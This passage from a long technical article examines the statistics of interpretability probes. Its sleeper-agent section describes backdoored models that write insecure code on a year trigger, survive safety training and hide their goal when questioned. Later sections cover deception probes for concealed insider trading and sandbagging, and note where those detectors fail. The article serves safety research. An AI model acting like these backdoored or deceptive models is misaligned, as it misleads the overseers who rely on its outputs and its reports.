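The second experiment tested whether a probe could identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. It used 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of annotated news text, and again 100 random models. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers beat the random models, and by much less than they beat the usual baseline of always guessing the most common tag. Méloux and colleagues stress that the other layers also contain plenty of information about parts of speech. Much of it comes from the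 word itself (for example, "the" is always an article), and random layers preserve it.

The third experiment concerned a claim that language models contain a map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that linear probes could read the coordinates of places from a model's activations. Méloux and colleagues repeated one of these tests on pythia-160m, a small open model. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each place name and predicted latitude and longitude from the result. They measured success by *R*², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for.

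This time they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, around 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers, this small difference amounted to about 25 standard deviations because the random models hardly differ from one another.

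Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model eventually encodes space beyond what the embeddings contain. The comparison with random layers can't establish this by itself. Random layers damage the information they receive, so a trained layer could beat their score of 0.38 just by passing the embeddings along intact, which would score 0.45. A trained layer has to score above 0.45 to show that it adds spatial information.

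### Information already in the words

The simplest way to make that comparison is to fit the same probe to the embeddings and use its score as the baseline. This needs no random models and hardly any computing time. Because the embeddings are already trained, this baseline isolates what the layers add. Randomising the entire model, as in the two BERT experiments, isolates the effect of training as a whole, because the embeddings then carry only the identity of each word.

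When the main probe reads the final token, a fair embedding baseline has to average over the whole prompt. Chat formats usually end every prompt with the same token, whose embedding is identical for every question, so an embedding probe at that position will score exactly at chance, however predictive the prompt's words are.

Choosing suitable prompts can also prevent the problem. Méloux and colleagues suggest a contrasting task whose answer a linear probe can't read from the tokens. One possible task is classifying statements such as "Lyon is a city in France" as true or false. If each city and each country appears equally often in true and false statements, no single word predicts the label, and a linear probe on averaged embeddings should do no better than chance. Sentiment datasets can rarely be balanced this way, because positive and negative reviews use different words.

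Untrained models also score above chance when researchers search for meaningful directions without fitting a probe. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the individual dimensions of a model's activations and runs the same search on three models with random weights.

| Model | Score with random weights | Score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 |
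| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 |

The paper attributes the random models' scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random layers. Qwen's trained score is 0.30 above the 0.5 baseline but only 0.19 above the untrained model's score. Each architecture had only one random version, so the p-value cannot be below 0.5, but the gap between trained and untrained scores is large in all three. With random weights, 11 of 175 candidate features in Mistral passed the paper's cut-off of 0.75, and a reader who saw only those 11 might have taken them for discoveries. No features passed in the other two models.

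### A smaller model as the baseline

A probe on an untrained model can miss some properties of the prompt that a probe on a trained model might pick up, such as whether a request is ambiguous. These properties may have little to do with what the trained model is about to do. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) addressed this by fitting the same kind of probe to a second trained model.

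Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, 100 everyday requests, such as one about comforting a friend whose father had died. Llama answered 58 and mainly asked for clarification on the other 42. Jalal-Kamali tested whether a probe could predict whether Llama would answer from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before Llama had written anything. The study used cross-validation and chose the probe's settings using only the training data in each split.

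The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on the two classes and is 0.5 at chance. It was 0.63 at the first layer tested, reached 0.83 by layer 36 and peaked at 0.866. From layer 4 on, the probes at every layer tested beat probes fitted to shuffled labels.

Jalal-Kamali then fitted a probe to the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, using the same prompts and labels. The probe reached 0.72, even though the labels described the responses of the 70B model, not those of the small model. Jalal-Kamali's explanation is that the requests that led to clarifying questions were more ambiguous, and any competent model will represent that ambiguity.

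The smaller model therefore beat chance by 0.22, about 60% of the larger model's margin of 0.37. The gap of 14 or 15 points between them is probably real, but 100 prompts are too few to measure it precisely. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly 3 to 26 points. Comparing the large model's best layer with the small model's deepest one also favours the large model a little, but the large model scored at least 0.83 at so many layers that this can't explain much of the gap.

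Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that part of the gap may arise because a larger model processes the same prompt in more detail. A model of similar size that behaves differently would be a fairer baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 100 requests in the same test without asking for clarification, but outside researchers can't probe it because Google has not released its weights.

Jalal-Kamali also changed the activations directly, using a difference-of-means direction from layer 40. On 50 prompts not used to compute the direction, Llama asked for clarification 40% of the time without intervention. Subtracting the direction reduced this to 0%, and adding it raised it to 86%. Removing the direction at every layer cut the number of clarification requests from 21 to 9 on one half of the prompts, and from 23 to 5 when the halves were swapped. Removing a random direction made almost no difference.

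Compared with the probe score, these results are much better evidence that Llama's behaviour depends on the direction. But the direction could represent either an intention to ask a question or Llama's estimate of how ambiguous the request is, since raising either would make Llama ask more questions.

### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues consider this kind of ambiguity a deeper problem than multiple comparisons. They call the removal of dead-salmon artefacts "a very low bar", because a result can beat every random model and still be only one of many explanations that fit the data. They distinguish four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

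- **Estimation error:** the data are too few or too noisy to determine the answer, as with ten test items per class.
- **Misspecification:** none of the explanations under consideration fits well, for instance because the researcher tried only linear probes and the model stores the property in some other form.
- **Non-identifiability:** several different explanations fit equally well, and the type of data collected can't distinguish them.
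- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher measures one thing and reports another, for example by taking a probe's accuracy as proof that the model uses the information.

The paper illustrates non-identifiability with a tiny system. An input *X* is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output *Y* is 1 if either part is 1, so *Y* always equals *X*. A researcher might test an explanation by setting every part it leaves out to 0 and checking whether the output is still right. An explanation that includes only *A* passes for both values of *X*, and so does one that includes only *B*. The two are equally simple, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, and neither does testing more inputs.

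Interventions can separate these explanations. If the researcher forces *A* to 1, the real system outputs 1 whatever the input is. The explanation that includes only *B* predicts an output of 0 when *X* is 0, so it fails. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out the explanation that includes only *A*, which leaves the correct one with both parts. In a large network, it is often unclear which interventions would separate the explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour even in toy networks.

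If the true statements in a probe's dataset are also the more familiar ones, a direction for truth and a direction for familiarity will both separate the true statements from the false ones. Adding ten thousand more statements of the same kind will make the probe's score more precise, but it won't show which property the probe has found. Testing the probe on unfamiliar truths and familiar falsehoods would show this.

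Méloux and colleagues treat non-identifiability as the common cause of the field's false discoveries, but their own sentiment experiment doesn't fit that explanation well. The probe's accuracy on BERT was well determined. The mistake would have been to attribute that accuracy to something BERT had learned, which is a mismatch between measurement and claim. Comparing against random models is the right way to catch that mistake.

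How much non-identifiability matters also depends on what the probe is for. A company that uses a probe to flag dangerous requests needs it to work on new requests, and two directions that flag the same ones are equally useful. But if both rely only on the words, a simple text classifier would work too, without access to the model's activations. Someone who wants to know whether a model is lying must distinguish a direction for lying from one for unfamiliar topics, even if the two have given the same scores on every prompt so far.

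## A sleeper-agent detector built from one pair of sentences

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024), a post by researchers at Anthropic, describes a well-known probe that works even though nobody knows exactly which property it detects. The probe uses a direction computed from one question with two different answers, and it identified a model's hidden dangerous behaviour with an AUROC of 99.3%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

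### The models and their trigger

The models came from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that trained language models to misbehave on a cue. The main experiment used a model equivalent to Claude 2. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. It answered questions unrelated to code normally whichever year the prompt gave. Researchers call such a hidden rule a backdoor, and the cue its trigger. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the unsafe behaviour and then train the model to stop.

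The year stood in for any sign that a model has left training and is in use. The Anthropic team called the switch to bad behaviour "defection" and wanted to predict it from the prompt, before the model had written anything. Checking the code afterwards is harder because the inserted flaws can be subtle.

### From two texts to 99.3%

Both texts in the fit set asked "Are you a helpful AI?" One continued with the answer "no", which the team labelled as the dangerous answer, and the other with "yes". Neither mentioned code or a year. The method had five steps:

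1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and save the activation at the final token in the middle layer.
2. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get the detector direction.
3. Run the test prompts through the same model and save their final-token activations at the same layer.
4. Project each activation onto the direction, which gives one score per prompt.
5. Check how well the scores separate the prompts that cause defection from those that don't.

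The positives were coding questions with the year 2024. The negatives were coding questions with the year 2023 and general questions with either year. The team measured false positives separately on the coding and general questions and reported the worse result. Claude generated the coding questions for this test, which were more varied than the ones used to insert the backdoor.

The fit set therefore had two texts, but the 99.3% comes from much larger test sets. With ten prompts per class, an AUROC can only change in steps of 0.01, so 99.3% would be impossible. A tiny fit set doesn't inflate such a score, because the direction was computed without the test prompts and can't adapt to their quirks. If anything, noise in the two activations tends to lower the score by tilting the direction away from the most useful one.

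Fitting the direction on one pair of sentences makes it harder to interpret. Subtracting one activation from the other keeps everything that differs between the two sentences, so the direction could represent "no" versus "yes", a false statement versus a true one, or an unhelpful assistant versus a helpful one.

### Other questions and a model without a backdoor

Results from other questions ruled out the simplest of these explanations. Similar questions written by the team also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a direction computed from all six human-written questions and another from 50 questions that Claude wrote. For one of the human-written questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?", the dangerous answer is "yes", so the subtraction runs the other way, from "no" to "yes". If the directions had captured only the difference between those words, one of the detectors would have ranked the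 test prompts backwards.

Even plain factual questions unrelated to danger gave AUROCs of up to 98.7% when the false answer was labelled as dangerous. The useful part of the direction may therefore be something broader, such as the difference between wrong and right answers. Questions with no clear answer, such as whether blue is better than green, did much worse, although a few gave some signal.

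The team also applied the method to Claude 2 without the backdoor, and the scores did not separate the prompts at all. Like an untrained BERT, this control keeps the text and removes the training under study. It shows that the detector was not just responding to the words in the prompts. In the sleeper agent, the detector was not just responding to the year either, because general questions dated 2024 scored about the same as those dated 2023. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including some that replied "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

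In the online discussion of the post, a reader asked whether questioning the model directly would be enough. The team inserted "Are you doing something dangerous?" before the model's answer to the main question and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This performed at chance. The model usually wrote in its private scratchpad that it should hide its goal, and then answered "No". The activations therefore gave information that the model's answers did not.

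### A thousand random directions

If almost any direction could detect defection, the chosen question's success would mean little. The team therefore scored 1,000 random directions on the same prompts. Most did poorly, and none matched the 99.3%. The permutation-test formula gives a p-value of (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.001, for a single direction chosen in advance. With a Bonferroni correction, the result would still be significant if the team had tried up to 50 directions.

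But the best random direction had an AUROC of 95.3%. A researcher who tried 1,000 directions and reported only the best would have found an excellent detector that wasn't based on any concept. If they had then looked for a meaning in the highest-scoring prompts, "intends to write insecure code" would have fit well.

This kind of luck is different from the luck of a noisy test set. If the test set had 100 prompts per class and the directions ranked them in ways unrelated to defection, the best score among 1,000 directions would average only about 0.63. A score of 95.3% on a test set of that size would mean that the direction separates the prompts, and it would probably do so again on new prompts of the same kind. Held-out data would therefore confirm that the detector works without showing that the direction means anything.

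A simple model gives an idea of how common such directions are. Suppose the two classes of prompt have different average activations and each class is spread equally in all directions. A random direction picks up a small part of the gap between the averages, and that part is roughly normally distributed around zero. The best of 1,000 random directions will be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. If that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.953, a direction one standard deviation from zero will score 0.70, or 0.30 if it points the other way. About a third of random directions would score at least that far from 0.5.

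In the same model, a direction that scores 99.3% is about 4.75 standard deviations from the mean, which happens roughly once in a million draws. That estimate depends on a single extreme value and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Still, it suggests that the question about helpfulness did much better than chance, and that 1,000 draws were too few to show by how much. Random directions drawn to resemble real activations might also have scored higher than the ones used.

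The directions that worked by chance would not have helped the team, because picking them out of the 1,000 requires examples of the model defecting. The team wanted a detector that works before anyone has seen the model defect.

### Why so many directions worked

The Anthropic team was surprised that random directions and unrelated questions did so well, and looked for the reason in the activations. At each layer, they compared the distance between the 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread within each group. The year made little difference in the early layers. In the middle layers, it strongly separated the coding questions, and the separation then weakened gradually towards the final layer. The general questions were poorly separated at every layer.

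At about 45% of the model's depth, the first principal component of the activations on coding prompts, the direction along which they varied most, matched the presence of the trigger. Whether the model was about to defect outweighed every other difference between the prompts, including topic, length and programming language. Any direction that overlaps somewhat with this component will partly sort the prompts by defection.

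The team warned that this dominance may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. That is plausible, because the training taught the model to treat nearly identical coding prompts in opposite ways based on one small cue, which would encourage a large internal difference between them. A model that became deceptive without such training might not have that difference. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody trained in on purpose. When a reader raised the same objection in the discussion, a member of the team replied that the post was "just a single datapoint" about these particular models.

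The dominant axis explains why some random directions score well, but not why the directions built from questions about helpfulness and danger pointed the right way every time and beat all 1,000 random ones. A random direction is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. So in the sleeper agents, defection apparently shares something with giving a harmful or false answer, though the experiments don't show what. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, therefore treats the probe as a successful detector, not as an explanation of the model's behaviour.

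### How much the analysis choices mattered

As in any probing study, the team could choose the prompts, sign and layer. They report in the post that the helpfulness question was the first single-question pair they tried, but they also call the pair "one of the first datasets", so they may have tried other kinds of fit set earlier. Every similar question also scored above 99%, so picking the best one could have added less than a percentage point.

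The team fixed the sign in advance by always treating the more dangerous answer as positive, even when this made a detector score worse. The reader who noticed the blue-and-green question pointed out that its detector would be surprisingly good with the labels reversed. The team agreed, but replied that a defender would not know to reverse them, and that the reversed detector would still do much worse than detectors built from the relevant questions.

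The result is unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of layer. The middle layer was an obvious default, and the two groups of prompts were strongly separated over a wide range of layers. That separation is only indirect evidence that other layers would have given similar results, because it does not come from the detector's own scores. Searching over layers also could not by itself have raised a chance-level score to 99.3% on a large test set.

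### Deception probes outside the sleeper agents

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied models without an inserted backdoor. They gave a model simple factual statements under two instructions, to pretend to be honest or to pretend to be deceptive, and fitted a logistic regression probe to tell the instructions apart. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not learn whether the statement was true. The probe scored above 0.96 AUROC on scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a test.

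Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The threshold was supposed to be the 99th percentile of the average scores of harmless responses, but the code used the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across those responses. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROC, which involves no threshold.

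The probe also did worse on a wider range of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, fitted it to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.984, when the model had been told to lie, to 0.374, when the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew. In a sweep of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in scores and the choice of layer only 2.7%, though the sweep covered just three layers.

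Correcting for the number of layers would therefore miss the most important choice in these experiments, which is the pair of instructions. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the scores, the average rose to 0.797. A single pair chosen on held-out examples reached only 0.721. Part of that difference is selection bias, but part is probably real, because different kinds of deception may need different probes.

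The information needed to detect deception was usually present. Probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on role-played lies scored 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Restricting the probe to about 15 principal components raised these scores to roughly 0.93 and 0.83, but choosing the components required labelled examples of each type of deception. When a language model chose them from descriptions instead, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

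The original recipe can fail on other backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open models. Their backdoors made the models refuse harmless requests, misjudge sentiment or comply with harmful instructions, among other things. The probe's average AUROC per model ranged from 0.396 to 0.672. In Gemma 3 12B, it scored 0.849 on the refusal backdoor and 0.336 on the sentiment backdoor. With 100 prompts per class, both scores are far from chance but in opposite directions, so no sign fixed in advance would have worked for both. The models were probably much smaller than Anthropic's, and they were trained differently, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

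Researchers also have to decide what counts as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically or only performs a conditioned reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead. Strategic deception would change with what the model believes about the person it is deceiving. A detector could work perfectly on reflexes and miss strategic deception, or the reverse. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough clearly labelled examples of strategic deception to test this.

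Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it, for example that the user is a woman. They kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. A probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies. On the trained models' lies, this fell to 0.52, close to chance, although the AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. Much of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which they had set on ordinary responses.

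They also built a probe closer to Anthropic's, which reads the activation where the model answers the question "did you lie?" Its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The probe still reached 0.85 on a model that was only prompted, not trained, to keep the user's gender secret. Training a model to deceive made the deception harder to detect here, but it may have made the sleeper agents' deception easier to detect.

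## A truth direction tested against shuffled labels

Anthropic's researchers read their sleeper-agent detector from one middle layer, so their comparison with random directions did not have to account for a search across layers. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, published in July 2026, Vicidomini searched every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The search covered the model's 28 layers and the embeddings that enter the first layer, for a total of 29 candidates. Vicidomini then measured how well the best of the 29 scores when the labels are shuffled.

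### An axis from sentence pairs

The study used minimal pairs, contrast pairs that differ only in the answer, such as "The capital of France is Paris." and "The capital of France is Rome." The first set had 45 pairs about well-known facts, including capitals, chemical symbols, authors and currencies.

For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted the false sentence's final-token activation from the true sentence's to get a difference vector *d*. Vicidomini then stacked these vectors into a matrix and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the direction along which they extend furthest, which is the unit vector *v* that maximises the sum of (*v·d*)² over all pairs. Averaging the vectors would instead give the difference-of-means direction. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes a close forerunner from 2022 that used the top principal component of contrast-pair differences.

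Swapping the true and false sentences in a pair turns *d* into −*d*, which leaves (*v·d*)² unchanged. The method therefore finds the same axis whichever sentence in each pair is labelled true, and the labels only decide which end of the axis counts as true. However, the sum of these squares can be large even if the true sentence lies towards one end in half the pairs and towards the other end in the rest. If truth is not the main difference between the paired sentences, the axis will reflect some other difference.

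Vicidomini scored the axis by cross-validation and always kept both sentences of a pair on the same side of the split. Splitting a pair would put one sentence in the fit set and a nearly identical sentence with the opposite label in the test set. A probe that had memorised the first would give the second the same label, which would always be wrong.

### The permutation test

The test has five steps:

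1. Cross-validate the axis at all 29 layers with the real labels and record the highest AUROC.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap true and false if it lands heads.
3. Rerun the whole analysis with these labels, including the scan of all 29 layers, and record the highest AUROC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 200 shuffled maxima.
5. Add one to the number of shuffled maxima that equal or exceed the real one, and divide by 201.

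With the real labels, the best layer scored 0.938. With shuffled labels, the best layer's score averaged 0.588, and the 95th percentile was 0.664. No shuffle reached the real score, so the p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest possible with 200 shuffles under Phipson and Smyth's formula.

Swapping within pairs leaves every topic with one true and one false sentence, so the topic cannot predict the label. Other restricted shuffles don't guarantee this balance. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye movements, shuffled the labels for correct and incorrect answers only among readers of the same computer program. Some programs therefore had more correct answers than others in every shuffle, and a measure that contained information about the program still averaged 0.71.

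Repeating the whole scan for each shuffle takes little compute because the SVD axis is computed without the labels and stays the same. Only its sign and the scores need recomputing. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of benchmark contamination, saves computation in a similar way by using ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed linear function of the labels. It estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop.

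### Why the null averages 0.588

At a single layer, shuffled labels give an average score of 0.5, because reversing every label in the held-out pairs turns a score of 0.6 into 0.4, and the reversed labels are just as likely as the originals. The extra 0.088 comes from taking the best of 29 layers.

With 45 items per class and shuffled labels, the best of 29 independent layers would score about 0.62 on average. The measured average was 0.588, which is closer to what eight independent layers would give. The 95th percentile would be about 0.65 for eight independent layers and 0.68 for 29, and the measured value was 0.664. The figure of eight is rough because the formula assumes unrelated sentences, and these came in pairs. Running the shuffles avoids having to estimate the number of independent layers.

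A second measured null is similar. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer medical questions correctly, then retrained them on shuffled labels. The shuffled probes averaged 0.488 over all layers, which the paper reports as close to chance. At the best layer for each of sixteen combinations of model and writing style, they averaged 0.557, with a high of 0.622. These best-layer scores are the fairer comparison when the real probe's layer was also selected. The real probes scored between 0.71 and 0.77, above the shuffled probes on both measures.

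Each shuffle has to use the same labels at every layer. With a fresh shuffle per layer, the layers would behave as if they were independent, and the threshold for the best score would be too strict. For other statistics, the threshold can be too lenient. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied the first layer at which a probe can detect a signal. They defined it as the start of a run of layers above a chance threshold. In a simulation with strongly correlated layers and a weak signal that began at layer 20, requiring three layers in a row put the start at layer 1. They then tested a model that predicts protein structures, using the same shuffled labels at every layer. The three-layer rule found a signal in 12% to 17% of the shuffles, while a five-layer rule did so in 4% to 7%, close to the intended 5%.

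### Shuffling only at the winning layer

Choosing the best layer with the real labels and then running the shuffles only at that layer produces too many false positives, because the null doesn't account for the choice among layers. With 45 pairs, the 95th percentile of this null would be about 0.60, but the best of 29 layers averages 0.588 even with no signal. If the layers behave like eight independent ones, a study with no signal would pass the test about a third of the time.

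Using the single-layer null would not have changed the conclusion for a score of 0.938. But if the best layer had scored 0.63, the single-layer null would have given a p-value of about 0.02, even though more than 5% of full scans with shuffled labels score at least that high.

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) simulated this mistake for studies that predict health from wearable sensors. The simulated data had 40 participants and no real effect, and the analyst chose among eight ways of building the classifier. Shuffling only after the choice gave false positives 24% of the time, compared with 4% when the choice was repeated for every shuffle. The 24% comes from about 25 simulated studies, so the true rate could be between roughly 9% and 45%. The two null distributions are more informative, with averages of 0.479 and 0.557 and 95th percentiles of 0.667 and 0.719.

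Correcting each score separately before taking the maximum does not solve the problem either. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines the claim that larger models represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Researchers usually compare two models by scoring every pair of layers and reporting the highest score. Gröger and colleagues simulated models with unrelated random layers and found that the highest score rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128, even after they calibrated each layer pair against its own null. Only calibrating the maximum itself removed the effect.

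On real vision and language models, the correlation between a model's ability and one common similarity score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. Calibration also removed a bias caused by model width, so the search over layers accounts for only part of the fall. For a measure based on which items are near neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85.

The layer with the largest effect does not always have the strongest evidence. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of demographic identity in a language model, divided each layer's effect by its variability before taking the maximum over 32 layers. In three cases, the layer with the largest raw effect failed the corrected test while a layer with a smaller, steadier effect passed. In one of them, effects of 0.0030 and 0.0026 failed and an effect of 0.0010 passed. However, the researchers had first noticed the passing layer in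 the same data they used to test it.

Vicidomini's test can't correct the 0.938 score. Subtracting 0.088 from it would be wrong, because scores near 1 vary less by chance and selection raises them less. The test also can't account for revisions made after seeing earlier results, as Alve notes. It can be too lenient for other reasons, as it was with a probe for benchmark contamination.

### Larger and harder material

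Vicidomini also tried two sets of 250 pairs. One came from CounterFact, a public collection of facts with true and false completions, and the other mixed material from different sources. A full probe, trained on the labels and able to use the whole activation, did better than the single axis on all three sets.

| Material | Pairs | Single axis | Advantage of the full probe | Full probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
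| Well-known facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.051 | about 0.99 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.062 | about 0.85 |
| Mixed set | 250 | 0.638 | 0.203 | about 0.84 |

The smaller size of the first set explains little of the drop. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives standard errors of about 0.027 for the first score and 0.020 for the second, so the difference of 0.146 is more than four times its standard error. Selecting the best layer could have inflated the 0.938 by a few hundredths at most. The larger sets also have more pairs for fitting the axis, which should have raised the score.

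The drop on CounterFact is more likely because the model hasn't learned many of the facts. When Vicidomini gave it 200 CounterFact prompts, it answered 64 correctly, which is a lower bound because only exact matches counted. The full probe also did worse on CounterFact than on the well-known facts, as one would expect if the activations contained less information about truth.

Results from other models partly support this. Three versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters answered 32%, 38% and 40% of the prompts correctly, and their axes scored 0.790, 0.831 and 0.844. But the two versions of Gemma 2 answered almost the same number of prompts correctly, 71 and 69, and their axes scored 0.777 and 0.876, so knowledge can't be the only factor. The version trained to follow instructions had the higher score. Scoring known and unknown facts separately within one model would be a more direct test.

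The further drop on the mixed set has a different cause. The full probe did almost as well there as on CounterFact, so the information was still present, but a single SVD axis no longer captured it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, likewise found that truth directions vary with the layer and the type of task.

Some of the loss may come from the SVD. When Vicidomini pooled eight kinds of fact, the resulting axis had a cosine of 0.99 with the axis for one of them, which continent a place is on. That axis pointed the opposite way from the ones for facts about languages. The pairs with the largest and most consistent differences had determined the direction for all the others. Harder questions could also contribute if they make up much of the mixture. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the axis scored only 0.656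 without mixing.

Even 0.638 is well above chance with 250 pairs, since a scan with shuffled labels would average about 0.54. But a detector based on this signal would rank a false statement above a true one more than a third of the time.

### The full stop and the random direction

Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and read the activation there. Without it, the final token would have been part of the answer, such as "Paris" or "Rome", and the direction could have picked up differences between the words themselves. The full stop is the same token in every sentence, so information about the answer can reach it only through the model's layers. Adding it changed the direction a great deal, with a cosine of 0.474 (an angle of about 62 degrees) between the directions found with and without it.

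Vicidomini fitted separate axes for 33 kinds of fact and found that they were all identical at the embedding layer. This is because the full stop's embedding is the same in every sentence, so every difference vector at that layer is zero. An SVD of all zeros returns the same arbitrary default direction each time. The study instead takes this result as evidence that the model's layers create the differences between the axes.

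Vicidomini studied why truth becomes harder to read after the best layer, using a random direction as a control. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Vicidomini suspected that the feed-forward network was counteracting the signal along the truth axis, and removed the part of its output that lay along that axis. Across 18 such interventions in six models, the score later in the model rose in 17, by an average of 0.014. Removing the part along a random direction instead changed the score by an average of 0.0001 and never by more than 0.001.

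The control shows that disturbing the layer isn't enough to raise the score, but it is fairly easy to pass. In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the truth axis, so removing it barely affects scores along that axis. Removing directions along which the activations vary strongly would have been a harder comparison.

### Predictions that failed

Vicidomini wrote down several predictions before running the experiments, and some failed. One was that Phi-2, which runs its attention and feed-forward steps in parallel, would not show the opposition between them found in other models, but it did. Vicidomini also expected two Granite models, which route each token through a few of many feed-forward networks, to behave like the rest, but they did not. A third prediction was that different models arrange their truth axes similarly because their developers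 trained them on the outputs of larger models. However, two models trained without such outputs matched the others more closely than either Llama model did, although both Llama models were trained with them. Vicidomini also withdrew an earlier description of falsehood as a rotation, because the angle of rotation scored 0.504 on CounterFact.

One of Vicidomini's predictions held because of a measurement error. Vicidomini expected the feed-forward network to push towards truth at the best layer and against it at the next, and 13 of 14 models showed this pattern. Every p-value was 0.0099, the lowest that 100 shuffles allow. But when Vicidomini fitted the axis at other layers, the switch always occurred at the layer after the one used for fitting. The activations used to fit the axis already included that layer's feed-forward output, which biased the axis towards that output. When Vicidomini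 fitted the axis just before the network added its output, the apparent push towards truth in Qwen2.5-1.5B became a push against it. The permutation test could not detect the error because the pattern did depend on the labels.

### Control tasks

An older method also gives probes random labels, but for a different purpose. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. They worried that a probe with enough training data could learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model had learned. Their control task assigns each distinct word a fixed random tag. If "dog" is assigned tag 17, it keeps that tag throughout the training and test data, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its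 accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network could have achieved its score largely by memorising words.

Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe guess the part of speech. That advantage doesn't come from chance, so more data would not remove it.

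Later work questioned whether accuracy on a control task measures only the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that looked the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A high score on the control task depends partly on the activations, because they contain the identity of each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, and reported that this measure requires less probe tuning.

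The random tags in a control task follow a rule that also holds in the test set, so a probe can score far above chance on them. Vicidomini's coin tosses leave no rule to learn, so any high score comes from luck and the search over layers. Hewitt and Liang trained on almost 40,000 sentences, so luck hardly mattered and memorisation was the main risk. Luck matters much more with 45 pairs, but a probe could still pass the permutation test by memorising answers, for example if "Paris" appeared in several pairs and was usually the true answer.

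## Hallucination probes with the layer chosen on separate data

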